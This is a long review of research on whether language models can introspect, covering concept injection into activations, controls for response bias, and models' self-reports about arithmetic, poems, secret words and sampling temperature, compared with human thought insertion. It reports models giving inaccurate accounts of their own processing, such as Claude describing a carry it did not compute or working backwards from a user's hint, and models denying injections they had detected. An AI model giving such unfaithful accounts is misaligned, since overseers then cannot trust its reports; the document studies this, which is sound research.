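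Whether a model detects an injection still depends on the concept injected, even if the model can't name it. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection 97% of the time when the concept was "trees" and never when it was "monuments". Their results also suggest that detection and naming use separate mechanisms. Gemma was best at noticing injections in the middle layers, but when a prefill made it claim a detection and it only had to name the concept, it was more accurate the later the layer of the injection.

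*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can identify what was injected into its activations, as well as notice the injection. The study tested six models that accept images. On each trial, the model received a picture and had to report the main object in it, whether a thought had been injected, and what the thought was. With a plain grey picture, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection and gave the exact word for the injected concept in 31.3% of trials. When asked instead for the first word that came to mind, with the same injection, it gave the concept in only 3.3% of trials.

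If the injection only made the model more likely to say the word, we might expect these rates to be closer. The comparison isn't conclusive, because asking for any word may bring up strong competitors, such as "apple", that asking about an injected thought does not. Also, of the five models that could follow both sets of instructions, only Gemma did better when asked about thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B claimed an injection in 61% of trials but named the concept in only 3.3%, as Lederman and Mahowald would predict.

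### Seen or thought?

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model can keep an injected concept separate from what is in the picture. Gemma often confused the two, reporting the injected concept as an object in the blank grey picture in 22.7% of trials at the standard strength and 51% at twice that strength.

They also injected patterns at the tokens that represent the picture, instead of at the answer. For this they used visual concept vectors, made from the model's activations while it processed images of the object.

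| What the researchers added | Gemma reported the concept as visible | Gemma reported an injected thought |
|---|---|---|
| A concept, at the answer | 22.7% | 44.7% |
| A visual concept, at the picture | 46.7% | 0% |
| A random pattern, at the picture | 0% | 46.0% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the random pattern was four times as strong as the others and the injection at the answer was in a later layer. The contrast between the last two rows is still important. Gemma could report that something was wrong when the pattern added at the picture was meaningless, but it reported a pizza when the pattern meant "pizza". The researchers had altered its activations in both cases, so alteration alone did not determine whether it reported an injected thought. That seems to have depended on whether the model could treat the alteration as part of what it was looking at.

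Gemma also did worse when the picture showed a real object unrelated to the injection. It claimed an injected thought in 15.3% of trials instead of 44.7%, and correctly named the thought, without also reporting it as visible, in 2.7% instead of 34.7%. Asking about the injection before asking what was in the picture reduced that success rate to zero.

Some wordings produced false positives instead. Gemma made only three false claims in 972 trials without an injection, but under one paraphrase of the instructions, also without an injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects. It named associations with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. A model's low false positive rate under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

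The confusion also appeared when the researchers did not ask about thoughts. For each of 108 photographs, they injected a visual concept for an object that was not in it and asked Gemma for a one-sentence caption. Gemma mentioned the absent object in 87% of the captions, and never did so without an injection.

### What a "yes" responds to

A small model's "yes" may be no evidence that it noticed a change in its activations. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much this raised the model's score for "YES" relative to "NO". After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "NO", it appeared to detect the strongest injections in the lowest layer 97.3% of the time. But those injections raised the relative score for "YES" by 3.19 when the question was about injected thoughts and by 3.22 when it was about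 something impossible, such as breathing underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999.

A general push towards answering "yes" would not help the model in two further tests. When told that one of ten sentences contained an injected thought, the same model identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was in the middle or later layers.

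The small Llama model therefore had accurate information about where the injection was, even though its "yes" did not depend on that information. The experiment in which OLMo 3 had to find one altered sentence among nine gave a similar result. But an altered sentence may attract more attention than its neighbours. The model could then give the sentence's number without representing it as altered, particularly since the question already stated that one of the sentences had been altered.

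Larger models do better on the plain yes-or-no test. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B questions with obvious answers during an injection, it rarely changed a correct "no" to "yes". The main exception was a question about whether it had a special interest in fruit. It answered "yes" in 22.7% of trials, which fits its tendency to name apples.

A stricter control keeps the wording of the experiment and changes only what the model has to detect. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half of the trials a researcher would give it the feeling of having hands. They then injected an unrelated concept and asked whether it had hands that it could feel. At one setting, Qwen said yes in 29% of its coherent answers, and it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

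At that layer, Qwen claimed an injected thought in 53.9% of its answers on average, so the question about injection still made a difference. But the likelihood ratio falls to only about 2 if the comparison is with false claims to have hands instead of with undisturbed control trials. The same kind of injection prompted both true reports of a machine-specific state and false reports of a human one. A disturbed model seems more likely to accept whatever strange condition the question describes.

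Lederman and Mahowald also showed the models a transcript of another model taking the test, and asked whether that other model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way. When the tested model had itself received an injection, at many layers it said yes about the other model as often as about itself. When the injection was at some early layers, it said yes much more often about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states.

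They have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they gave Qwen a similarly long prompt about itself, it also claimed few detections. When they used a short prompt about another model, the difference shrank but often did not disappear.

In Lindsey's design, the only unusual trials are the injected ones. To test whether models were just reacting to anything odd, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations unaltered but tells the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a certain concept and relates everything to it. When they could answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called these trials injections.

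That mistake is understandable, since an obsession planted by somebody else resembles an injected thought, and the models had no better option. The results were more damaging when Singh and colleagues offered the right answer as a third choice. Llama performed close to chance and leaned towards reporting a change to its activations, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed. All three models had largely reproduced Lindsey's results in the simpler test.

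But the models do not react to every oddity in the text. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, the stray "Bread." at the start of the conversation produced a false claim only when there was also an injection. An instruction to be obsessed with bread probably changes much more of the model's processing than one misplaced word does.

With these controls, the evidence is stronger that models can notice something is off than that they can identify the injected concept. In the larger models, an injection increases claims of an injected thought more than claims about hands or cows, and even a small model can locate the injection. But most models name the concept rarely, or no more often than the injection alone would lead them to. The main exception is Gemma 3 27B when given a blank picture and a favourable prompt. None of the open models in these tests has shown that it can distinguish altered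 activations from other unusual conditions. Claude might do better, but outside researchers can't inject concepts into it.

Passing the three-way test would not establish introspection in the sense Singh and colleagues require. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations at some layer become unusually large. Its reports would track the alteration and could be very accurate, even though the rule doesn't represent the activations as its own.

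### A default "no" that an injection can weaken

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind Gemma 3 27B's "yes" answers, using 500 concepts. They used a tool that breaks a layer's computation into many small features that each respond to particular kinds of input. One set of features, which they call gates, promotes the answer "No". The most important gate is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger.

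Hundreds of thousands of other features, in earlier layers, weaken the gates. The researchers call them evidence carriers. Each responds more strongly as an injection pushes the activations further in a particular direction. Some are related to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to things like emphatic interjections and the linking words of informal writing. When enough of them are active, the gates become too weak to support "No", and the model can answer "Yes".

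To test this, Macar and colleagues kept the injection in place but reset the leading gates to their normal activity. The model's claims of detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1% of trials. When a prefill made the model claim a detection anyway, it still named the concept in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% before the reset. The model therefore still had access to the concept, although it now usually denied that there was an injection.

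The researchers also copied the gates' altered activity into runs without a concept injection, and the model then reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. These reports were not quite false alarms, since the researchers had altered the model's activations, though without adding a concept.

This mechanism resembles a response bias in which almost any disturbance makes the model less likely to say "no", but it is more selective. If a concept vector worked only by pushing the model towards "yes", the opposite vector would push it towards "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts that it rarely detected.

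The default "no" seems to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of trials with an injection. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, like that of the agreeable copier in the worked example. The base models Lindsey tested also made many false claims, and none did better on injected trials than on controls.

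Macar and colleagues tested which part of post-training enables a model to detect injections. They started from a version of OLMo 3.1 32B that had finished its training on sample dialogues, then trained it further in several ways. They mainly compared training it to copy good replies with training it on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a negative score means the model claimed injections more often when there were none than when there were some.

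| Further training | Detection minus false positives, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Good replies only | −13.5 |
| Pairs of better and worse replies | +14.4 |
| The same pairs, shuffled | +0.6 |
| The same pairs, reversed | −21.8 |

The subject of the replies hardly mattered. Training on pairs of replies from any one area gave the model some ability to tell injected trials from controls, and leaving out any one area did not remove that ability. The model therefore did not need training about its inner states. A likely explanation is that learning to prefer better replies teaches a model to reliably answer "no" to strange questions about itself, and that its "yes" is informative only when it would otherwise say "no".

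The same default can hide what a model has detected. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which their models coherently denied an injection, and estimated what the answer would have been if it had come straight from a middle layer. The odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as they were without an injection, but the later layers reversed this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found similar suppression in a smaller Qwen model.

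Refusals are part of the reason Gemma reports so few injections. Earlier researchers had found that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Macar and colleagues removed that direction from Gemma and used a weaker injection than before. Claims of detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of injected trials, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. The altered model was almost 9 times as likely to claim detection when there was an injection as when there was none, but its claims were somewhat less trustworthy than the original model's.

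### Training a model to notice

Direct training produces much higher scores. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 40 concepts. In half of the examples, an injection changed the activations at only the last token before the answer, and the model learned to reply with a sentence that named the injected concept. The other half had no injection, and the model learned to deny detecting one. The examples used five questions and four injection strengths so that the model could not rely on a single wording or strength.

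Before training, the model usually answered that an AI language model can't detect thoughts. It claimed a detection on 3 of 240 injected trials and 4 of 60 controls, so it said "yes" slightly more often when nothing had been injected. After training, Fonseca Rivera tested it on 20 new concepts. At the weakest of the four injection strengths, it detected and named 17 of them (85%). It made no false claims of detection on 60 control trials.

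These samples are small, so the true success rate at that strength could plausibly lie anywhere between 64% and 95%. The control trials are also less varied than their number suggests, because a trial about volcanoes is the same as one about butterflies when nothing is injected.

Here too, the model detected injections more reliably than it named them, even though it had learned to do both in a single sentence. As the injections grew stronger, it continued to detect 95% of them, but the share it both detected and correctly named fell from 85% to 55%, partly because some answers got stuck repeating "I detect". That share averaged 70% across all four strengths.

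Fonseca Rivera's model had to retain information from an injection at a single token, so a disturbance that continued throughout the answer cannot explain why it named concepts correctly. It also named concepts that were not in its training examples, so it did not just memorize 40 patterns. But it may have learned only to translate a disturbance at one layer into a word, which is narrower than noticing its own states. Fonseca Rivera accepts this possibility and does not claim to have shown metacognitive representation. The training included only injected concepts and undisturbed trials, so the results don't show how the model would classify a prompt that told it to be obsessed with volcanoes.

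Fonseca Rivera and Africa later trained models that detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of new concepts, with no false positives. Macar and colleagues, who report these figures, add that the training made the models worse at refusing requests.

Singh and colleagues leave fine-tuned models out of their tests because training may install a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing an existing ability. Macar and colleagues have some evidence that Gemma already had much of the ability. They trained only one fixed vector and added it to the activations on every trial, with or without an injection. On 100 new concepts, this raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, still without false positives.

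A vector that never changes can't contain information about whether an injection has taken place or what was injected, so the rest of the network must have supplied it. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly makes Gemma more assertive in its reports. This suggests that, without the vector, the model often detects an injection but reports that there was none.

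## Do models give a human answer when the true one is mechanical?

Gemma 3 27B often denied an injection that it had apparently detected, so a model's report can follow a habit of speech even when the model has better information. These habits are easiest to see when the usual human description doesn't fit the model. For example, a model that adds two numbers by a method not taught in school would be wrong to say it used the school method.

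### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 to get 95 without writing out any steps. The researchers traced the internal features that led to the answer and found two parallel paths.

One path made a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 and getting something near 92. The other path worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. The rough estimate takes the place of carrying, because it rules out 85, the answer someone would get if they forgot to carry.

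When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The tracing showed no such steps. It captures only a fraction of what a model computes, so it may have missed a carry, but the two paths are enough to produce the answer.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn mental arithmetic without anyone showing it a method. Geiping makes the more general point that models do not observe their own internal states during training. If so, ordinary training would not correct an explanation that describes a valid way to do the arithmetic but not the way the model did it.

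*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that this standard is too strict, because people don't report their neural activity either. Like the model, they give reasons that would make sense of the answer. The reply works as a justification, since carrying the 1 does show why the sum is 95. But "I carried the 1" is also a claim about the steps taken, which is very different from a claim about neurons. A person who had added 60 to 36 and subtracted 1 could say so, and would be wrong to say that they had carried. The model's reply may therefore justify the sum correctly but misdescribe how the model computed it.

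Nobody seems to have put the same question to a newer model while tracing its computation. The nearest follow-up, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), studied three successive post-training stages of Olmo-3-7B on sums of two, four and six digits. Probes could predict from the activations whether a column of the sum would receive a carry. This doesn't confirm the school explanation, because a model can contain this information without performing a carry. In Claude's case, for example, "near 92 and ending in 5" already implies that the tens digit is 9 and not 8.

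Dalton therefore tried to reverse the carry inside the model to see whether the answer would change to match. On 64 pairs of sums, one technique produced exactly the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at the earliest stage and 12.5% at the final one. A second technique, also tested on 64 pairs, never produced it. The model may not use the carry as the school method does, or the techniques may have missed where it does so.

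Carries mattered more clearly when the models wrote out their working. When Dalton blocked attention to written steps that used a carry, the models' subsequent predictions changed more at the two later stages than at the earliest. "I carried the 1" can therefore be false when a model answers immediately but at least partly true when the same model has written the carry down, where anyone can read it.

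The wording of a model's explanation doesn't show whether it describes what the model actually computed. When Anthropic traced Claude's internal computation on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, it found that Claude did represent the square root of 64 along the way, as its written steps implied. When Claude needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the tracing found no evidence of one. When the user gave a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

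One possible remedy is to train models on correct descriptions of their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether a model can learn to do this for itself better than another model can do it. Singh and colleagues warn against treating such an advantage as introspection. A model already works with its own internal representations, while another model must first learn to translate them, so the first should do better even without introspection.

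### A poem read aloud

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* compares two self-reports, one on a subject people often write about and one on a subject no human could know from experience. For the first, Comsa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini wrote six lines in rhyming couplets and described six steps. According to this description, it had jotted down words and phrases, pictured a family of elephants on the savanna, and "read the poem aloud several times" while adjusting the rhythm.

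The model could not read anything aloud, and this version had no hidden reasoning where it could revise a draft. Comsa and Shanahan consider a charitable reading, in which "thinking about" elephants means activity in the parts of the network that represent them. They still find imitation by far the most plausible explanation and do not count the story as introspection.

Some of what poets say about their work may nevertheless be true of a model. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", represented "rabbit" before it began the line. The line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed that concept, and in "green" when they injected "green". If Claude had said that it chose the rhyme first, it would have been right. But many human poets would say the same, so the statement could be accurate without being grounded.

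Claims about bodies are easier to judge, because a chatbot has no body. The small OLMo 2 assistant whose diaries described walks and jogging could also write as a machine. Šekrst found that it produced suitable content in 12 of 25 entries when asked for the diary of a fictional AI. Disturbing a model can also produce false claims about a body, as when Qwen3-235B agreed during an injection that it could feel its hands.

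### A secret with no hiding place

A model may also report a choice it has not made. In Hangman, one player thinks of a secret word and the other guesses its letters. A chatbot will readily take the first role, but Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that an ordinary chat system has nowhere to store the word.

Suppose the user has guessed "a" and "e", and the model has shown the pattern "_ a _ e". Both "game" and "lake" fit. The user then guesses "g", which is correct only if the word is "game". A human host would remember which word it was, but the model's reply depends only on the conversation so far, which is the same in both cases.

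This argument rules out a free choice between the two words, but a model could still play consistently if it always settled on the same word after the same opening. This is plausible, since assistant models tended to settle on one topic when Asvin G. and Lindsey asked them to think of a food or a sport.

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether models keep to one secret word in a guessing game. They played partway through the game, then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, and the researchers also document failures in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

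A reasoning model can choose a word in its hidden reasoning, so the statement "I have thought of a word" may be true when the model writes it. But standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning, including the word, before the next turn. When the researchers gave models a private memory that lasted between turns, their answers were consistent again. Whether a model's claim to be keeping a secret is true can therefore depend on the software around the model, which it may have no information about.

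Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, measured how often the supposed choice changes. They told a model to secretly pick one of ten numbers. After each yes-or-no question, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had picked. GPT-4o changed its reported choice on 43% of turns, and at least once in every game. Its public answers apparently contained no contradictions, so the other player would not have noticed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number on every turn, but when it had to choose among ten named things, it changed on only 12% of turns.

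Luo and colleagues describe this as a hidden goal that drifts. The results fit equally well with the model having no goal and picking a new one each time it was asked. On either reading, "the number I selected" is a phrase from human games that refers to nothing stable in the model. The models could keep to a target when the conversation stated it.

### A setting that no human has

The second self-report that Comsa and Shanahan examine concerns sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The network gives each possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

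pᵥ = exp(zᵥ / T) / Σ exp(zᵤ / T)

where zᵥ is the score for token v, T is the temperature, and the sum covers every token u in the vocabulary. A low temperature favours the likeliest token, and a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. The table shows the effect with invented figures for a model that has just written "Elephants are" and has only three possible next words.

| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
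|---|---|---|---|
| large | 91% | 70% | 59% |
| grey | 7% | 20% | 25% |
| purple | 2% | 10% | 16% |

The software applies the temperature setting after the network has computed its scores. The network never receives the setting, so the setting can affect the network's later computation only through the words the software picks.

When Comsa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. In some replies, it confused its sampling temperature with the body temperature of a living organism and denied having the latter.

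They had more success when they asked the model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", remarked on the unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH".

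Comsa and Shanahan count these answers as minimal introspection. By their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Here the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reached its answer by reasoning about that style. The story about the poem has no such causal chain behind it. The model also could not have copied its answer about temperature from human self-descriptions, since people have no temperature setting, or memorized it in training, since the user sets the temperature for each conversation.

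In Lindsey's terms, the definition requires accuracy and grounding but not internality. Comsa and Shanahan also chose their examples to clarify a concept. They did not measure how often the model was right, but they mention that its judgements were not always accurate.

### Reading the temperature off the page

Song and colleagues suspected that the models were judging how creative the sentence was. To test this, they asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, running each prompt three times at each temperature.

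All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often when the sentence was about a fictional creature.

The second experiment used only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. Song and colleagues had each model judge the sentence it had just written, one of its own sentences shown to it separately, and another model's sentence. The models did no better than guessing, and no better on their own sentences than on others'. We would expect this if they relied on the adjective in the prompt. A model that answers "HIGH" to every crazy sentence is right half the time, because equal numbers of those sentences came from high and low settings.

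The comparison has one flaw. The software sampled a model's verdict on its latest sentence at the temperature in question, but sampled the other verdicts at temperature zero. A high temperature may therefore have garbled some of the self-judgements. But that can't explain why models judged their own sentences no better than other models' sentences when all the verdicts were sampled at zero.

Temperature is specific to machines, but models still confabulated when reporting on it. Published explanations associate a high temperature with odd, creative text, and the models applied this rule to sentences that were odd because someone had requested oddity. A model can't borrow a person's experience of a state that only machines have, but it can confabulate from what people have written about machines. The early answers about glitch tokens showed that models can also confabulate without such material.

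### Evidence that anyone could use

Even if the models had judged their temperature correctly, they would have relied on text that anyone could read. Song and colleagues compare this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say they have a fever, and their body caused the reading, but few people would call this introspection.

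Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, imagines a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then infers from its style whether they were anxious at the time. They could do the same with a stranger's paragraph. Zakharova thinks a model that infers a high temperature from a text in this way lacks a feature of real introspection. Someone who feels hungry may be mistaken about whether the feeling is hunger, but cannot sensibly wonder whose hunger it is. The model can be wrong about whose text it was, and models do sometimes claim to have written transcripts that other models wrote.

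Zakharova requires more than tracking, since a judgement based on style could still be reliable. Comsa and Shanahan suggest that a model could do the same reasoning in a hidden monologue. This would hide the evidence from the user, but the model would still be reading its own text, and an outsider could get similar text by prompting it.

A model could in principle estimate its temperature better than an outside reader by comparing the words the software picked with its own predictions. In the elephant example, if we measure surprise by the probabilities at temperature 1, the average surprise of the chosen word is 0.49 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.80 at 1 and 0.99 at 1.5. Over a long reply, the model could make this estimate from the difference between actual and expected surprise. A request for a crazy sentence should distort the estimate much less, because the model's predictions would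 already give strange words higher probabilities. An outside reader would have to run the model to get the same figures.

The models Song and colleagues tested evidently didn't do this with single sentences. But Asvin G. and Lindsey found directions in Llama's activations that represent surprise, so a model may already have some of the information it needs. An experimenter could test for this ability with replies of several hundred words, varying the requested style independently of the temperature and having another model judge the same replies.

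## Do human reports of alien thoughts already supply the words?

The argument from machine-specific states starts from the fact that no human author has been in the state that a model reports. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that it matters, because many people have said that somebody else put a thought into their mind. A model that had learned from their accounts would need to change only the details to describe a pattern that a researcher had added to its activations.

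*Thought Insertion Clarified* (Ratcliffe and Wilkinson, 2015) quotes a patient who had thoughts such as "Kill God" and said that they came from "this chap, Chris". If the thought were "bread" and its source were a researcher, the report could pass for one of Claude Opus 4.1's successful answers about concept injection. A patient quoted in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions* (Frith, 2005) even used the verb "inject", complaining that "they are injecting unhappiness into my brain".

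Models' training data probably contains these reports many times over, because writers on the subject keep reprinting the same few. In the most famous one, from 1970, a patient says that the television presenter Eamonn Andrews "treats my mind like a screen" and flashes thoughts onto it. It appears in work by Frith, in work by Ratcliffe and Wilkinson, and in López-Silva's *Making sense of the doxastic approach to thought insertion* (2024). Fiction also contains many telepaths and possessed characters.

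The experiment's prompt supplies much of the rest of the wording. It mentions a researcher and injected "thoughts", which gives the model an outside agent and a name for the event before any injection takes place. Lindsey quotes an answer from a trial without an injection, in which Opus 4.1 denied any "externally introduced concept or word intruding into my thinking". The model used the vocabulary of alien thoughts even to deny having one, so that vocabulary alone can't be evidence of an injection.

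The sceptic could also argue that human text teaches a model when to use these words, since people tend to disown a thought that doesn't follow from what they were thinking about. A concept that doesn't follow from the conversation might then prompt the model to talk of alien thoughts, much as an out-of-place sentence in a story would. But the report would then depend on the model's activations, so the sceptic would be explaining how a copied phrase becomes connected to a state, and no longer claiming that the model only copies.

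### Thoughts that belong to someone else

Psychiatrists call it "thought insertion" when a person experiences thoughts as someone else's. About a fifth of patients with schizophrenia report it, and it also occurs in other psychoses. Humpston and Broome, in *Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion*, compare it with related symptoms. Some patients say that other people can hear their thoughts, or that something is taking their thoughts away, but those thoughts are still the patient's own, whereas a patient with thought insertion says "these thoughts are not mine".

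Humpston and Broome separate the experience from the patient's explanation of it. In their account, patients usually start out disoriented, wondering whether the thoughts are theirs, and only later, if at all, settle on a story about who put them there. Patients often speak in metaphors because ordinary language has no good words for what has happened, and Opus 4.1's reports are also full of comparisons.

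Researchers disagree about whether the outside agent is part of the experience. López-Silva quotes Saks, who wrote of ideas that "belonged to the houses", which had put them in Saks's head. According to endorsement models, Saks experienced the ideas as coming from the houses and believed the experience. According to explanationist models, the ideas only felt wrong in some way, and Saks later attributed them to the houses to explain that feeling. López-Silva looks for a middle ground. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson think it plausible that patients add the agent, partly because patients seem much surer that a thought isn't theirs than about how anyone else is involved.

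This dispute matters for the comparison with models because the prompt had already named an agent. When Lindsey used a prompt that didn't mention injections, two answers suggested awareness of the injected concept, and neither mentioned anyone putting it there. With "amphitheaters" injected, the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing". Two answers are very little evidence, but they fit the suspicion that the model got the outside agent in the other transcripts from the prompt.

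### Thoughts that are unwanted but one's own

An intrusive thought is unwelcome, but the person who has it still regards it as their own. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson give the example of suddenly wondering how somebody would react to a punch on the nose. *Classification of intrusive thought patterns* defines intrusive thoughts as "thoughts that arise independently of intention and are difficult to control".

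Nearly everyone has unwanted intrusive thoughts. In *Part 1—You can run but you can't hide*, Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues assessed 777 university students at 15 sites in 13 countries, and 93.6% reported at least one such thought in the previous three months. Doubts were the most common kind, and repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones, were the least common. In *The Mediating Role of Misinterpretations and Neutralizing Responses to Unwanted Intrusive Thoughts*, more than half of the participants without a diagnosis reported three different types of disturbing intrusive thought.

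*Involuntary Cognitions in Everyday Life* describes an early study by Rachman and De Silva, who included "of internal origin" in their definition of an obsession. Of 124 non-patients, 99 reported such thoughts. Raters with clinical experience were fairly good at recognizing non-patients' obsessions but poor at recognizing patients' obsessions. The content was apparently similar, but the patients' thoughts lasted longer, came more often and were more intense.

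How intrusive a thought feels can therefore vary separately from what it is about. In *Development and validation of the Sensitivity to Intrusiveness Questionnaire*, Akerman-Nathan, Huppert and Kalanthroff (2026) base a questionnaire on this distinction and test it on 615 people. They cite recent findings that distress from intrusive thoughts depends more on the person than on the thought. If people write about intrusiveness this way, a model can learn to call any concept intrusive, including "dust".

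The AI newsletter Transformer covered Lindsey's experiments under the headline *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*. The human comparison is slightly wrong, because an intrusive thought is one's own, while Opus 4.1 reported that something had come from outside. Such articles also create a new difficulty for researchers, because a model trained after they appeared can learn that language models describe injected concepts as alien thoughts, without having to make the connection itself.

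### Actions that someone else controls

Some patients with schizophrenia say that an outside force controls their movements. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, quote one who said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." Such patients usually do what they intended to do, but it feels to them as though something else started the movement.

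Two other conditions come closer to what happens when somebody prefills a model's reply. In the first, the anarchic hand, brain damage makes a patient's hand grab doorknobs or scribble with a pencil against the patient's wishes. These patients recognize that they did not intend the action and may hold the hand down. But Frith points out that they typically say something is wrong with the hand, not that an alien force controls it. A model that calls the word "bread" an accident similarly disowns the word without blaming anyone.

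The second condition, utilization behaviour, can follow damage to the frontal lobes. Seeing an object makes the patient use it, even at an unsuitable moment. When a doctor asks why, the patient gives a reason, such as having thought that the doctor wanted it. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that these patients never form an intention and mistakenly experience the action as intended. Their explanations closely resemble the reasons that Opus 4.1 invented for saying "bread" after a matching injection. But on this account the patient has no intention, whereas the experimenter had given Opus 4.1 something that worked like one.

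### Owning a thought and producing it

Philosophers often analyse these reports by distinguishing ownership from authorship, which most of them call agency. I own a thought if it occurs in my mind, and I am its author if I produced it. *Agency and Anxiety* applies the distinction to a patient who said, "They inserted a computer in my brain", and felt that it was steering the patient left and right. The patient still had a sense of ownership, with no doubt about whose body was turning, but did not feel like the author of the movement. On the same analysis, an inserted thought occurs in the patient's mind but has another author.

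Humpston and Broome use "ownership" more strictly, to mean that the thought is one's own. In this sense, patients have neither ownership nor authorship of an inserted thought. Humpston and Broome contrast thought insertion with influenced thinking, in which something makes patients think a thought that they still accept as theirs.

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson doubt that the distinction helps. They argue that people own an inserted thought only in the sense that the experience is theirs, as it is when they look at a chair. The thing they experience still seems to come from somewhere else. A lack of authorship doesn't explain this either, because a tune can start in someone's head without effort or intention, and people don't conclude that it belongs to someone else.

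Concept injection is closer to influenced thinking than to thought insertion. The model did not produce the injected pattern by its usual processing, so it is not the pattern's author. But the pattern comes from the model's own activations, so it is the model's own way of representing the concept, even though the researcher activated it. The patient's thoughts were supposed to be Chris's, but the injected concept need not be the researcher's thought, because the researcher could run the software while thinking about something else.

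### Frith's comparator account

Frith's explanation of why a person might disown their own actions starts from how the brain controls movement.

1. The brain sets a goal, such as lifting a cup, and works out commands for the muscles.
2. A copy of the commands goes to a predictor, the forward model, which works out what the movement should feel like.
3. The brain compares this prediction with the sensations that arrive.
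4. If they match, it weakens the sensations and treats them as its own doing. If they don't match, the sensations are stronger and seem to come from outside.

This is why people find it hard to tickle themselves. Blakemore and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used their left hand to move a robotic arm, which made a second arm stroke their right palm with a piece of foam. The experimenters secretly delayed the stroke by up to 300 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more the stroke tickled, so the mismatch changed what people felt even though nobody noticed the delay.

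According to Frith, patients who report alien control rate their own touch as being as intense as somebody else's, which suggests that their predictions are failing. Healthy people also make monitoring errors. They noticed only about 70% of the time when experimenters replaced the view of their moving hand with a view of someone else's.

A failed prediction can't be the whole explanation, because patients with damage to the parietal lobe also have trouble predicting their movements but do not report alien control. Based on preliminary results, Frith therefore added that patients with schizophrenia may have an exaggerated sense that somebody is causing events. A patient who strongly feels that an action has an agent, but does not feel in control of it, would conclude that the agent is someone else.

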